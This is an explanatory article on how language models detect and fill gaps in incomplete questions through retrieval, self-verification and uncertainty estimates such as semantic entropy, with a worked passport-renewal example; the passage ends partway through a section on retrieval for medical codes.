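# How language models use retrieval and self-checking to fill gaps in a question without asking the user

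## What a question can leave out and where the missing piece can be found

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece based on the text before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Many of the questions people ask them are incomplete. Someone might ask how long a visa takes without naming the country, or ask for a price that changed last week. The model can look up the missing information (retrieval) or check its own draft before sending it (self-verification). It can also make an assumption and continue, decline to answer, or ask the user. Which of these can work depends mostly on where the missing information is.

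### What a model can answer from memory

During training, developers run a very large body of text through the model and adjust its internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until it predicts the next word well. The weights come to encode facts from that text, so a model can usually name Ulaanbaatar as the capital of Mongolia without looking it up. What a model can state this way is its parametric knowledge. When the weights encode a fact weakly or not at all, the model can still write fluent text, but the result is often a hallucination, which is a false or unsupported statement presented as fact.

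*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons for gaps in a model's parametric knowledge. A fact may never have been stored in the weights (an empty shelf), or it may be stored but the model can't recall it when asked (a lost key). To test for storage, the researchers give the model a Wikipedia passage that stops just before the fact and see whether the model can supply it. To test for recall, they ask four questions without the passage, two in each direction, such as where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without extra reasoning they could not recall 25–33% of them. The researchers chose facts from Wikipedia that do not change over time, so the high storage rates don't indicate whether models have stored last month's prices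 or the rules of a small town's parking office.

Parametric knowledge is also dated, because developers stop collecting training text at some point, called the knowledge cutoff. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives that model's cutoff as 30 April 2026. A model's reliable knowledge can end earlier than its training data. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* says Claude Haiku 4.5's training data ends in July 2025, but a comparison on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page puts the same model's reliable knowledge at February 2025, which the company defines as the date through which its knowledge is most extensive and dependable. Models' own answers about their cutoffs are unreliable. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) estimated from news questions that Grok-4's knowledge ran to late 2024, but the model's own answer was November 2023.

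Nothing marks an old fact as out of date, so a model may name a former office-holder as the current one. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) classifies such errors by matching each answer against a timeline of who held the post when. Questions that do not look time-sensitive are harder. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood called for action. The model relied on older, laxer American standards, did not mention the limit the European Union had set in February 2024, and gave no sign of doubt.

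### What retrieval and self-verification add

In retrieval, software turns the question into a search query, fetches passages from a search engine or document index, and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In a search agent, the model itself writes the queries, opens pages and decides when to stop. The text can come from the public web or, if the user allows it, from their own mailbox. Retrieval adds evidence that the model's weights lack, including anything newer than the training cutoff, and gives the reader a source to check. It helps only if the system searches for the right thing, and Pęzik and colleagues point out that a model with a search tool may still fail to detect that a question depends on the date.

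Self-verification is any procedure in which a model tests its own answer before giving it. The model may reread a draft for mistakes, or answer the same question several times and compare the results. Revising an answer without new outside information is called intrinsic self-correction. A second pass can catch an arithmetic slip, a contradiction, or a condition in the question that the draft ignored. It can plausibly recover a half-remembered fact as well. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning before the answer recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not state directly, and self-verification draws on the same stored knowledge, though it comes after a draft. A second pass does little when the model never stored the fact. The model can sometimes infer such a fact from others it did store, but the same researchers consider these answers less reliable and warn that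 relying on them may encourage hallucination.

### Sorting the gaps by who holds the answer

Researchers have mostly sorted incomplete questions by their wording. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) separates questions that lack an expected component from questions containing a word or name that could refer to several things. Tanjim, In and colleagues (2025), in *Disambiguation in Conversational Question Answering in the Era of LLMs and Agents*, use three categories, for problems with grammar, meaning and context. They also show that such categories are hard to apply consistently, since two earlier studies had put the same query, about Gwen Stacy's real name in a Spider-Man film, under different types. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks for AI agents, uses "underspecification" only for requests that lack critical information, which it distinguishes from requests with several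 valid interpretations. In the broader sense, a question is underspecified if it leaves out something that the one right answer depends on. Each meaning the question allows is called a reading.

Sorting gaps by who or what holds the missing piece is more useful for deciding what to do next, because none of the above shows a system where to look. For example, "How many goals did Argentina score in the World Cup?" lacks a year, which may be in the previous message or known only to the user.

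A user who has let an assistant read a mailbox and a folder of scanned documents might ask it, "Can I still renew my passport in time for my trip?"

| Holder of the missing piece | In the passport question | How the assistant can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Public sources | Current processing times and fees | Web search |
| The user's files or earlier messages | Expiry date, travel date, issuing country | Search of the mailbox and folder |
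| The model's memory | The general rule that many countries want a passport valid for some months after arrival | Recall, then a search to confirm the rule for this destination |
| The user's mind alone | Willingness to pay for a faster service | A question to the user |
| Nobody | Whether an unforeseen backlog will hold up this application | No method; the assistant can only point out the uncertainty |

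The assistant needs some missing pieces to find others. Processing times are public but vary by country, and the question doesn't include the country. The scanned passport shows it, so the assistant has to read the user's files before it can usefully search the web. The files may not be enough either. If the mailbox contains two bookings, perhaps only the user can tell which one is "my trip".

The model's memory is the risky source in this example. The weights may well contain processing times for the right passport office, but those times would date from whatever year the training text described, and the model would write them as fluently as current ones. A rule that changes slowly is safer to recall than a waiting time that changes every month.

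*Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the explicit information $\mathcal{E}$, which the user stated, from the implicit information $\mathcal{I}$, which is everything unstated that a complete answer needs. The ideal answer depends on both, but the model has only $\mathcal{E}$ and an estimate $\hat{\mathcal{I}}$, which it gets by inference or by asking. $\mathcal{I}$ includes both professional conventions that a textbook might supply and requirements that only this user can state. A clarifying question asks the user for the missing piece before the system commits to an answer. In the passport case, the assistant could skip that question and infer from an old receipt for priority boarding that the user pays for speed. But the receipt is evidence of a past choice, made at a different price and perhaps with an employer's money.

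Nobody knows the outcome of a future event, although plans for it may be public. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) makes this distinction in its instructions for judging answers written as of a given date. An answer may mention events that were already scheduled or announced by that date, but not results that came later. By that rule, the assistant can report that passport staff have announced a strike for next month, but not how long the strike will delay this application. On the length of the delay, it should abstain, which means withholding a definite answer, for example by saying that it does not know.

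If a question rests on a false premise, no source can supply the requested fact, because it does not exist. Someone who asks how long it takes to renew this passport assumes that it can be renewed. If the issuing country requires a new application instead, a search for renewal times may return accurate figures that do not apply, and a useful reply corrects the assumption.

Information that nobody has today may still become available later. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) mentions asking the patient, ordering a medical test and running a clinical study as ways to get missing information, and says that some gaps cannot be filled with any available evidence.

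### New evidence, reworked evidence and unspoken wishes

Retrieval brings in new evidence. Self-checking does so only if it includes a fresh search; otherwise it reworks what the model already has. Neither can reveal an intention that the user has not expressed anywhere.

Suppose, in the passport case, that the passport office quotes six weeks for its ordinary service and two for its fast one. If the mailbox shows a flight in twenty weeks, the answer is yes, whether or not the user would pay the fee for the fast service. If the flight leaves in ten days, the answer is no even with the fast service. If it leaves in four weeks, the answer depends on whether the user will pay, and more searching or rereading will not settle that. *LHAW* uses the term "outcome-critical" for missing information without which an agent consistently fails. Whether the user's attitude to the fee is outcome-critical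 here depends on the flight date, so checking the mailbox first can show whether the model needs to ask the user about it.

Better retrieval does not fill this kind of gap and can hide it. *PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026) gives the example of a legal assistant asked, "Am I entitled to redundancy pay?" The assistant finds the correct clause and replies that employees qualify after two years of continuous service, but the user has worked there for only fourteen months. The reply accurately reports a correct document, so checking it against its source would find nothing wrong.

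Baidya turns the choice of response into a rule. Let $V_{\text{known}}$ be the facts present in the question and the retrieved text, and $V_{\text{missing}}$ the facts that the answer requires and that neither contains. The incompleteness of a question $q$ is then

$$I(q) = \frac{|V_{\text{missing}}|}{|V_{\text{known}}| + |V_{\text{missing}}|}.$$

The system answers when nothing is missing and the evidence supports a complete line of reasoning. It asks when the user could supply what is missing, and abstains when no reply from the user would help. Baidya also proposes that the risk of hallucination rises with $I(q)$, but offers no statistical test of that. The fraction is a crude guide because it counts every fact equally. With nine facts in hand and only the travel date missing, the passport question scores 0.1, even though the travel date may decide the answer. The rule depends mostly on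 judging who could supply the missing fact, which varies with the system's permissions. An assistant with mailbox access can read a travel date that it would otherwise have to ask for.

Drawing on their work on search agents, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* that an agent should distinguish uncertainty that more searching can resolve from information that it must get from the user. Detecting either is a separate and hard problem, since the wording of a question often doesn't show that a fact is missing.

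### Why systems avoid asking, and what a silent guess costs

A clarifying question interrupts the user, and a string of them is tiresome. Tanjim and colleagues compare asking with the alternatives. A system can quietly rewrite the question into a precise one without interrupting the user, but they rate this as the high-risk option because the user does not normally see the rewritten question, and a wrong assumption carries through to the answer. Answering every plausible reading in one reply is safer but makes the reply longer. Asking the user is also safe, but it is the most disruptive option.

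Delay matters more as models take on longer jobs. In a live chat the user can reply in seconds, but someone who leaves an agent to prepare a passport application overnight may find in the morning that it stopped to ask a short question and the application isn't ready. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, says that GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask a question instead of making an assumption, so it may stop when the user expects it to continue. The guide suggests instructing the model to complete all the work the user has already authorised before asking anything. For the passport, the agent would read the files, find the processing times and fill in a draft form before asking about the fee.

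OpenAI (2025) leaves room for judgement in the Model Spec, its general rules for its models. It tells the assistant to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask "as appropriate". For example, an assumption about what the user would pay matters when the assistant submits a non-refundable application, but hardly matters when it reads a mailbox the user has given it access to.

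When a system guesses silently, the user gets no warning. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* describes models that assume values for facts they never asked about and then answer with confidence. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) points out that such a guess can carry errors into later decisions. Wen and colleagues note that with long research reports, a user may discover the mismatch only after reading the whole document, and must then work out what went wrong, rephrase the request and run the search again. In the passport case, the harm could go beyond wasted time. If an assistant assumes the ordinary service, finds a flight in four weeks and replies "No, you can't renew in time", it has the official waiting time right, but a user who would gladly have paid for the fast service may cancel the trip.

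## Recognising that a fact is uncertain or a question incomplete

An assistant that receives the passport question gets no list of what it lacks. It has to work out for itself that a waiting time in its weights may be out of date, or that "my trip" fits two bookings. Most methods start from a draft answer and estimate how likely it is to be wrong, using one or more of these signals:

| Signal | How the software gets it | Extra cost | What it needs |
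|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Reads how probable each piece of the answer was | Almost none | Access to the probabilities |
| Stated confidence | Asks the model for a number from 0 to 100 | A few more words | Only the model's text |
| Estimate that the answer is true | Shows the model its answer, asks "true or false?" and reads the probability of "true" | Several sampled answers and one more query | Access to the probabilities; solved examples help |
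| Agreement among samples | Asks the same question several times and compares the answers | One full answer per sample, plus the comparison | Only the model's text |
| Probe of internal activations | Feeds the numbers inside the model to a small classifier | Very little per question, once someone has trained the classifier | Access to the model's internals and a set of questions with known answers |

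### Signals from a single answer

A model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This product shrinks as the answer gets longer, so researchers often average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. A low average suggests that the model could easily have written something else.

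A low probability for an answer may only mean that the model could have worded it differently, and probability is a much weaker signal on long text. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports AUROC scores for Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The probability of the whole answer scored 0.76 on short factual questions and 0.52 on long-form text.

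Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which can make the answer's token probabilities a poor signal of uncertainty. This is likely because the chain has already settled the answer, so its tokens have probabilities near 1 whether it is right or wrong. Singal (2026) tested this in *When Thinking Hurts*, using models that answer questions about images. The spread of the answer's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.492 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which is about chance, and 0.716 for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. The same measure taken over the reasoning chain did better for both models, at 0.647 and 0.759. A developer therefore can't assume that a signal that works on one reasoning model will work on another.

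A model can be asked to state its confidence without access to its probabilities. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) asked three mid-sized open reasoning models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B) to give a numerical confidence score with each answer on 17 tasks. A single stated score had an average AUROC of 0.71 in mathematics, 0.74 in the other sciences and 0.69 in the humanities. Law had the lowest AUROC of any subject, at 0.57.

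AUROC measures only how well a model's stated confidence ranks its right answers above its wrong ones. A model that states 95% when it is right and 90% when it is wrong gets a perfect score, although a reader who trusts the 90% will be misled. Calibration, which is how well the stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right, needs its own measures. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), changing the prompt does not reliably fix overconfidence. Developers can also train a model to be calibrated by penalising the squared gap between its stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model is right on 70% of some group of questions, its average penalty on them is lowest when it states 70%.

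*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) compares its own method with both the estimate that an answer is true and the probe. For the estimate, the model samples several answers, reads the list, and judges whether its most probable answer is "(a) True" or "(b) False". The score is the probability of "a". The prompt also held up to 20 solved examples. For the probe, the researchers trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to predict from the numbers in the model's final layer whether the answer was correct. The probe worked less well on questions from a different dataset than the one it was trained on. That is a serious weakness for a general assistant, because its developers can't know in advance what people will ask.

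### Agreement among samples and semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues ask a model the same question repeatedly and measure how much its answers differ in meaning. The method is meant to detect what they call confabulations, which are claims that are wrong and also arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib under identical instructions, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a neighbouring one.

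Comparing only the wording of answers would not work, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Token probabilities can also mislead in the other direction, because, as *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) points out, a model may be confident of each token but uncertain about the overall meaning. Semantic entropy deals with both problems in three steps.

1. **Sample.** The system puts the same question to the model several times, with random choice among likely tokens switched on. Farquhar and colleagues used ten samples.
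2. **Group by meaning.** Two answers go into the same group if each one implies the other in the context of the question. A second language model makes this judgement; theirs was GPT-3.5.
3. **Compute the entropy.** If group $i$ holds a share $p_i$ of the samples, the semantic entropy is $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, measured in nats. (With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit.)

A fuller version of the third step weights each sample by its token probabilities, but counting the samples works about as well and needs only their text.

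Suppose a model without search answers "How many weeks does an ordinary passport renewal take?" ten times. Six answers mean six weeks, three mean eight weeks and one means three weeks. Then

$$H = -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 \text{ nats}.$$

For ten samples, entropy ranges from 0, when all agree, to $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, when no two agree. Unlike the size of the largest group, entropy also reflects how the remaining answers are split. If the four answers outside the largest group had all differed from one another, that group would still hold 60% of the samples, but the entropy would be 1.23.

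The entropy depends on how the answers are grouped. If the second model wrongly separated four answers of "six weeks" from two of "a month and a half", the entropy would rise from 0.90 to 1.28, although the first model's answers would be the same. Farquhar and colleagues report a real case in which Llama 2 Chat 70B, asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The grouping step treated these as different answers, so the method flagged a correct answer as a confabulation.

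The worse failure occurs when the entropy is 0. Suppose the office's waiting time has since risen to six weeks, but the training text gave the old figure of three. All ten samples give three weeks, so the entropy is 0, but they are all wrong. Sampling measures whether the model's answers match each other, and they match perfectly when the weights firmly encode an outdated fact. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not address errors of this kind.

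In 2024, semantic entropy was a clear advance. Averaged over six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families and five sets of questions, its AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.698 for the model's estimate of whether its answer was true, 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.687 for the probe. The researchers withheld the passages that normally accompany some of the questions because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them. The results therefore concern small, older models answering from memory.

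Long answers need an extra step, since a paragraph contains many claims and two drafts may simply cover different ones. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split each text into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes a simpler variant that generates 25 new drafts and sorts them by whether they support a claim, contradict it or do neither.

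*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) confirms that the blind spot at zero matters in practice, finding that semantic entropy misses many hallucinations because the model gives nearly identical answers in every run. The paper proposes further training that rewards varied answers, so that the answers disagree when the model is guessing. This could plausibly expose a guess the model is unsure of, but it is harder to see how it would expose the three-week figure above, which the model would repeat in more varied words.

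### Reasoning models: two samples instead of ten

Sampling a reasoning model ten times produces ten full chains of reasoning, and Del and colleagues allowed up to 60,000 tokens for each. They therefore tested how much each extra sample helps. They measured agreement as the share of samples that gave the most common answer, and also tried averaging that share with the model's stated confidence in that answer. If two samples agree, with stated confidences of 90% and 80%, the combined score is the average of 1 (the agreement) and 0.85 (the mean confidence), or about 0.93. If they disagree, the agreement drops to 0.5.

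| AUROC | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 sample | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Stated confidence, 8 samples | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Agreement, 8 samples | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Both combined, 2 samples | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Both combined, 8 samples | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

Combining stated confidence with agreement between answers worked better with two samples than either signal alone did with eight. With the same number of samples, agreement alone, the signal behind semantic entropy, did slightly worse than stated confidence. This may be because a reasoning model already tries and discards several solutions in a single chain, so a second chain adds less. Most of the tasks were multiple choice, and all the models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the exact figures may not apply to an assistant like the one in the passport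 example. The questions were also complete, so the results don't show how the signals behave when a question is missing information.

### Why one score cannot tell ignorance from ambiguity

If ten sampled answers split evenly between two meanings, the semantic entropy is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. At least three situations can produce this split. The model may not know a date and be guessing between two, in which case it needs to search. The question may allow several right answers. For example, a model that knows both main factions in the English Civil War may name each half the time when asked for one, and it doesn't need to do anything further. Or the question may be ambiguous, as when someone asks how long a passport renewal takes and the model gives the ordinary waiting time in five samples and the fast one in the other five. The model then needs to check the user's files or ask the user.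 Researchers call uncertainty from missing knowledge epistemic, and uncertainty from the question or task aleatoric.

The Civil War question comes from *Why Don't You Know?*, in which Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) tested how these situations affect confidence scores. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single right answer, one that accepts any of several, and one missing a key detail, so that nobody could answer it without clarification. They ran 16 scoring methods on GPT-4.1 and four open models, none of them reasoning models. To evaluate each method, they discarded the answers with the lowest confidence first and tracked how much the average quality of the rest improved. A method scores 1 if it orders the answers perfectly and 0 if it does as well as random discarding.

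Every method did best on questions with one right answer. Semantic entropy scored 0.589 on these questions, 0.429 on questions with several right answers, and 0.444 when the researchers mixed complete and incomplete questions. Stated confidence scored 0.611, 0.262 and 0.422 respectively.

The two drops have opposite causes. With $N$ equally good answers, each gets a probability of only $1/N$, so the uncertainty score is high even if the model can give all of them. When a question is incomplete, the model often uses the same reading in every sample, so its answers agree and the score is low. On incomplete questions that the models answered anyway, the uncertainty scores were lower than on complete questions that they got wrong. A developer who raised the uncertainty threshold enough to ignore harmless variety would let even more of the incomplete questions through.

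Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) had reached a similar result in *The Illusion of Certainty*, using questions for which they knew how often each answer should come up. Existing uncertainty estimators worked well on unambiguous questions but were close to random on ambiguous ones.

Asking several different models removes part of the problem, since they may not all settle on the same reading. To build training data, Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, use the entropy of answers across models to decide which questions deserve a clarifying question. They found that entropy was not enough here either, because some questions with scattered answers were still answerable under reasonable assumptions, and some with consistent answers lacked essential information. They added a model that reads only the question and judges whether something is missing, and another that makes the decision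 when this judgement conflicts with the entropy.

### Comparing the readings

A more direct way to separate the two is to make the readings explicit. The system asks a model to list clarified versions of the question, has each version answered several times, and compares the spread of answers between readings with the spread within each. For a question $x$ with readings $r$ and answers $Y$, the part due to ambiguity is

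$$\underbrace{H(Y\mid x)}_{\text{total spread}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_r p(r\mid x)\,H(Y\mid x,r)}_{\text{average spread within a reading}}.$$

The question "How long does a passport renewal take?" could be about the ordinary service or the fast one. In each of the three cases below, the two readings are equally likely and the model answers each one ten times. Half of the twenty answers are "six weeks" and half are "two weeks", so the total spread is 0.69.

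| Ordinary service | Fast service | Spread within readings | Part due to ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 say six weeks | 10 say two weeks | 0 | 0.69 |
| 8 say six, 2 say two | 2 say six, 8 say two | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 5 say six, 5 say two | 5 say six, 5 say two | 0.69 | 0 |

In the top row, the model has an answer for each service, and the only missing information is which service the user means. In the bottom row, the model has neither waiting time, so naming the service doesn't help and the model should look up both times.

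*From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman et al., 2026) argues that the answers can distort this calculation. If the model has no information on the fast service's waiting time and outputs "six weeks" for both, the total spread is 0 even though the question is still ambiguous. A clear question can also look ambiguous, because the model is sensitive to wording and may give different answers to two clarified questions that mean the same thing.

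Their alternative lists clarified versions of the question without answering it, groups those that mean the same, and computes the entropy over the groups. It can also weight each reading by how likely it is. For example, "Whose face is on the ten-dollar bill?" could refer to American, Canadian or Australian money. Equal weights give an entropy of 1.10, but if the American reading has a weight of 90% and the others 5% each, the entropy falls to 0.39, and an assistant could reasonably just answer.

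On three sets of questions, about general knowledge, images and databases, this raised the average AUROC for spotting ambiguous questions from 60.85 to 63.34 (out of 100), while using 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens. Detection is still poor. Given one clear question and one ambiguous one, the method scores the clear question as more ambiguous more than a third of the time.

Some of that error may come from the labels. One of the three sets is AmbigQA, a standard collection from 2020, and *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) found that many AmbigQA questions are labelled "ambiguous" without good reason. For example, "What is the latest version of iPhone software?" is labelled ambiguous because the annotators had rewritten the question for three different release dates. A method that correctly classifies it as clear is therefore marked wrong.

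### ConfuseBench: asking models why they are stuck

The methods above infer the cause of uncertainty from patterns in the output. Asking the model for the cause would take less computation. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces ConfuseBench, which tests whether models can identify the cause. Each case gives the model a question and some documents, and the model fails to answer for one of three reasons, each with its own remedy.

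- **Missing documents.** The model answered correctly with the right documents, then failed after the researchers removed some of them and added others. The remedy is to search.
- **An ambiguous question.** The researchers used questions from AmbigQA or had GPT-4o remove key details from clear ones. The remedy is to ask the user.
- **Limited ability.** The answer was in the documents and the model still got it wrong. The remedy is to reason step by step.

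The researchers drew 50 cases of missing documents, 50 ambiguous questions and 30 cases of limited ability from each of five datasets, 650 in all. For each case, the tested model had to choose between searching, asking the user and reasoning further. A model that always asked the user would be right only on the ambiguous questions, which make up 50 of every 130 cases, or 38%.

None of the six models did much better than that. Qwen2.5-72B chose correctly in 55% of cases, GPT-4o in 49%, DeepSeek-V3 in 46%, Mistral-7B in 45%, Qwen2.5-7B in 42% and Llama-3-70B in 41%. Most errors came from wrongly treating the question as ambiguous. GPT-4o recognised 76% of the ambiguous questions but only 19% of the cases with missing documents and 20% of those beyond its ability. Llama-3-70B recognised 97% of the ambiguous questions because it called almost everything ambiguous, and it recognised just 2% of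 the cases beyond its ability. In one example from the paper, the user clearly asks for the best yoga class in New York, the search returns a page about London, and the model asks whether the user meant London.

This looks like the opposite of what Goloburda and colleagues found, where models almost never asked for clarification. But the tasks differ. The models in that study were free to answer, and did, while models in ConfuseBench read that the question is hard to answer and have to pick a cause. The prompt's wording may add to the bias, because it mentions an ambiguous question and unsatisfactory documents as possible reasons for the difficulty, but not the model's own limits. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o's score from 49% to 57% but lowered Qwen2.5-72B's from 55% to 50%, so part of each score seems to reflect the prompt.

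Liu and colleagues got better results by having the model write the follow-up question it would need answered, then checking what kind of answer that question has. If the follow-up only restates the user's question, the problem is probably the model's ability. Otherwise, the system supplies a made-up answer to the follow-up and prompts the model for a different one. If the follow-up is "Which city?" and the made-up answer is "New York", a model easily offers "London", so several answers are possible and only the user can choose. If the follow-up is "Which yoga classes are there in New York?", a model that lacks this information tends to repeat the made-up answer, which suggests that the missing piece is a single fact that a search could find.

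With this method, GPT-4o chose correctly 61% of the time, and the quality of its final answers rose from 0.68 to 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the bias partly reversed, with GPT-4o now recognising 62% of the cases with missing documents and only 36% of the ambiguous questions. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so these percentages are poor estimates for current systems. The test scores the diagnosis separately from the answer and would work just as well on newer models.

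### Ambiguity that depends on the model

Tang and colleagues, writing in October 2026, argue that how a model should handle a question depends on which answers that model can give, and not on whether the question is classed as ambiguous for all models, as it has been so far. Their example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that can name both actors should find out which film the user means, but a model that can name only Johansson has no other answer to give, whatever the user replies.

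One approach defines $\mathcal{W}(x)$ as the set of answers that are correct under some reading of the question $x$, and $\mathcal{M}(x)$ as the subset of those answers that the model can supply. The model should abstain if $\mathcal{M}(x)$ is empty, answer if it contains one answer, and ask a clarifying question if it contains two or more. Readings that lead to the same answer count as one, so a clarifying question is worthwhile only if the reply could change the model's answer.

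Unlike Tang and colleagues, Nahum and colleagues count a question as ambiguous even when its interpretations have the same answer. "What is the tallest building in the world?" may have the same answer whether height is measured to the highest occupied floor or to the tip of the spire, but they still consider it ambiguous because a later question could depend on which measure the user meant. If the user asks only one question, Tang and colleagues' definition avoids a pointless interruption.

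Nobody can read $\mathcal{M}(x)$ off a model directly, so Tang and colleagues estimate it with a loop called CircleClar.

1. The model lists all the plausible answers to the question, six times over, and the software merges duplicates.
2. For each candidate answer, the model writes a clarified question that should have exactly that answer, such as "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 animated film?"
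3. The model answers each clarified question ten times without seeing the candidate.
4. A candidate stays in the set if it is the most common answer and comes back in at least six of the ten.

Step 3 catches answers that the model listed but can't reproduce, but it takes many calls. Even two candidates require 6 lists, 2 clarified questions and 20 fresh answers, a total of 28 calls before any grouping.

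The researchers tested two Qwen3 models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 on AmbigQA, on 100 questions whose labels they had corrected by hand, and on database requests. They measured the overlap between the estimated and true sets of answers with F1, a score from 0 to 100 that penalises both missing and extra answers. On the corrected questions, GPT-5.4-mini scored 74 with CircleClar and 64 with the older approach of clarifying the question before collecting answers. GPT-5.5 scored 69 with CircleClar and 78 with the older approach. CircleClar came first in seven of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. Its check mainly removes false candidates, and stronger models produce fewer of those, so the gain shrinks as models improve. CircleClar also did best in most settings when the model had to choose between answering, asking and abstaining, and it beat simply telling the model the rule.

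Like semantic entropy, the loop doesn't catch an error when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. It can also miss a reading of the question that the model doesn't list by itself, even if the model could answer it if someone spelled it out.

The definition has a further problem for an assistant with a search tool, because Tang and colleagues tested what models can answer from memory. Under their rule, a model that knows only the 2016 film should answer "Scarlett Johansson", and a user who meant the 1967 film gets a wrong answer with no warning. The rule does not cover readings that a model can recognise but not answer, which are the ones where a search would help most. In the passport case, an assistant may know that the ordinary and fast services have different waiting times without remembering either time. Under the rule, it should abstain. If it looks up both times first, it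 has two answers and a good reason to ask the user which service they would pay for.

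## Deciding whether to search, and searching

To look up the two waiting times, the assistant needs software that can find a few relevant paragraphs among millions. A basic retrieval system runs that software once per question, while a search agent can run it many times and has to decide whether each search is worth making.

### From a document to a passage in the prompt

Most retrieval systems work in four steps. The software does the first one in advance.

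1. **Split.** The software cuts each document into passages, often of a few hundred words, because the useful part of a long page may be one sentence.
2. **Search.** It compares the query with every passage, by shared words, by similar meaning or by both, and keeps the best matches.
3. **Rerank.** A slower and more accurate model puts those matches in a better order.
4. **Fill the prompt.** The software pastes the top few passages into the prompt with the question, usually with their sources so that the answer can cite them.

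Retrieval software splits documents into passages, and a split in the wrong place can separate a passage from the information needed to understand it. Suppose a passport office lists its waiting times in a table under the heading "Applications from abroad", and the software splits the document between the heading and the table. The passage with the times no longer shows who they apply to. Letting passages overlap, or copying the heading into each one, reduces this risk.

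Keyword search gives a passage points for each query word it contains, with more points for rarer words. If $n$ of the $N$ passages contain a word, a common weight for it is $\ln(N/n)$. In a collection of 10,000 passages about travel documents, "passport" might appear in 5,000 and get a weight of 0.7, while "Ulaanbaatar" appears in 10 and gets 6.9. Passages that name the city will therefore rank highest when someone asks about renewing a passport in Ulaanbaatar.

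Embedding search can match a query to a passage that shares none of its words. A model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between a query $q$ and a passage $d$ is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}.$$

The cosine similarity of two embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent texts, is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have little in common. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training models, uses a typical set-up in which the model E5 makes the embeddings and the index FAISS finds the closest ones. This kind of search can connect "How long will I wait?" with "Processing takes six weeks". It is weaker on exact strings, such as two form numbers that differ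 by one digit, so many systems also run a keyword search and merge the results, which is called hybrid search.

An embedding model processes the query and the passage separately, while a reranker processes them together. The reranker is therefore more likely to detect that a passage about renewal times concerns driving licences. Processing every passage this way would take too long, so the reranker receives only the best few dozen.

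### What a simple lookup fixes

Retrieval works especially well when the missing information is an entry in a list that software can search. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, tested this with SNOMED CT, a standard vocabulary that assigns a numeric code to each clinical concept. They gave hospital discharge summaries to Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and asked for the code of each medical term. Without retrieval, 10.9–19.3% of the models' codes did not exist in the current American edition.

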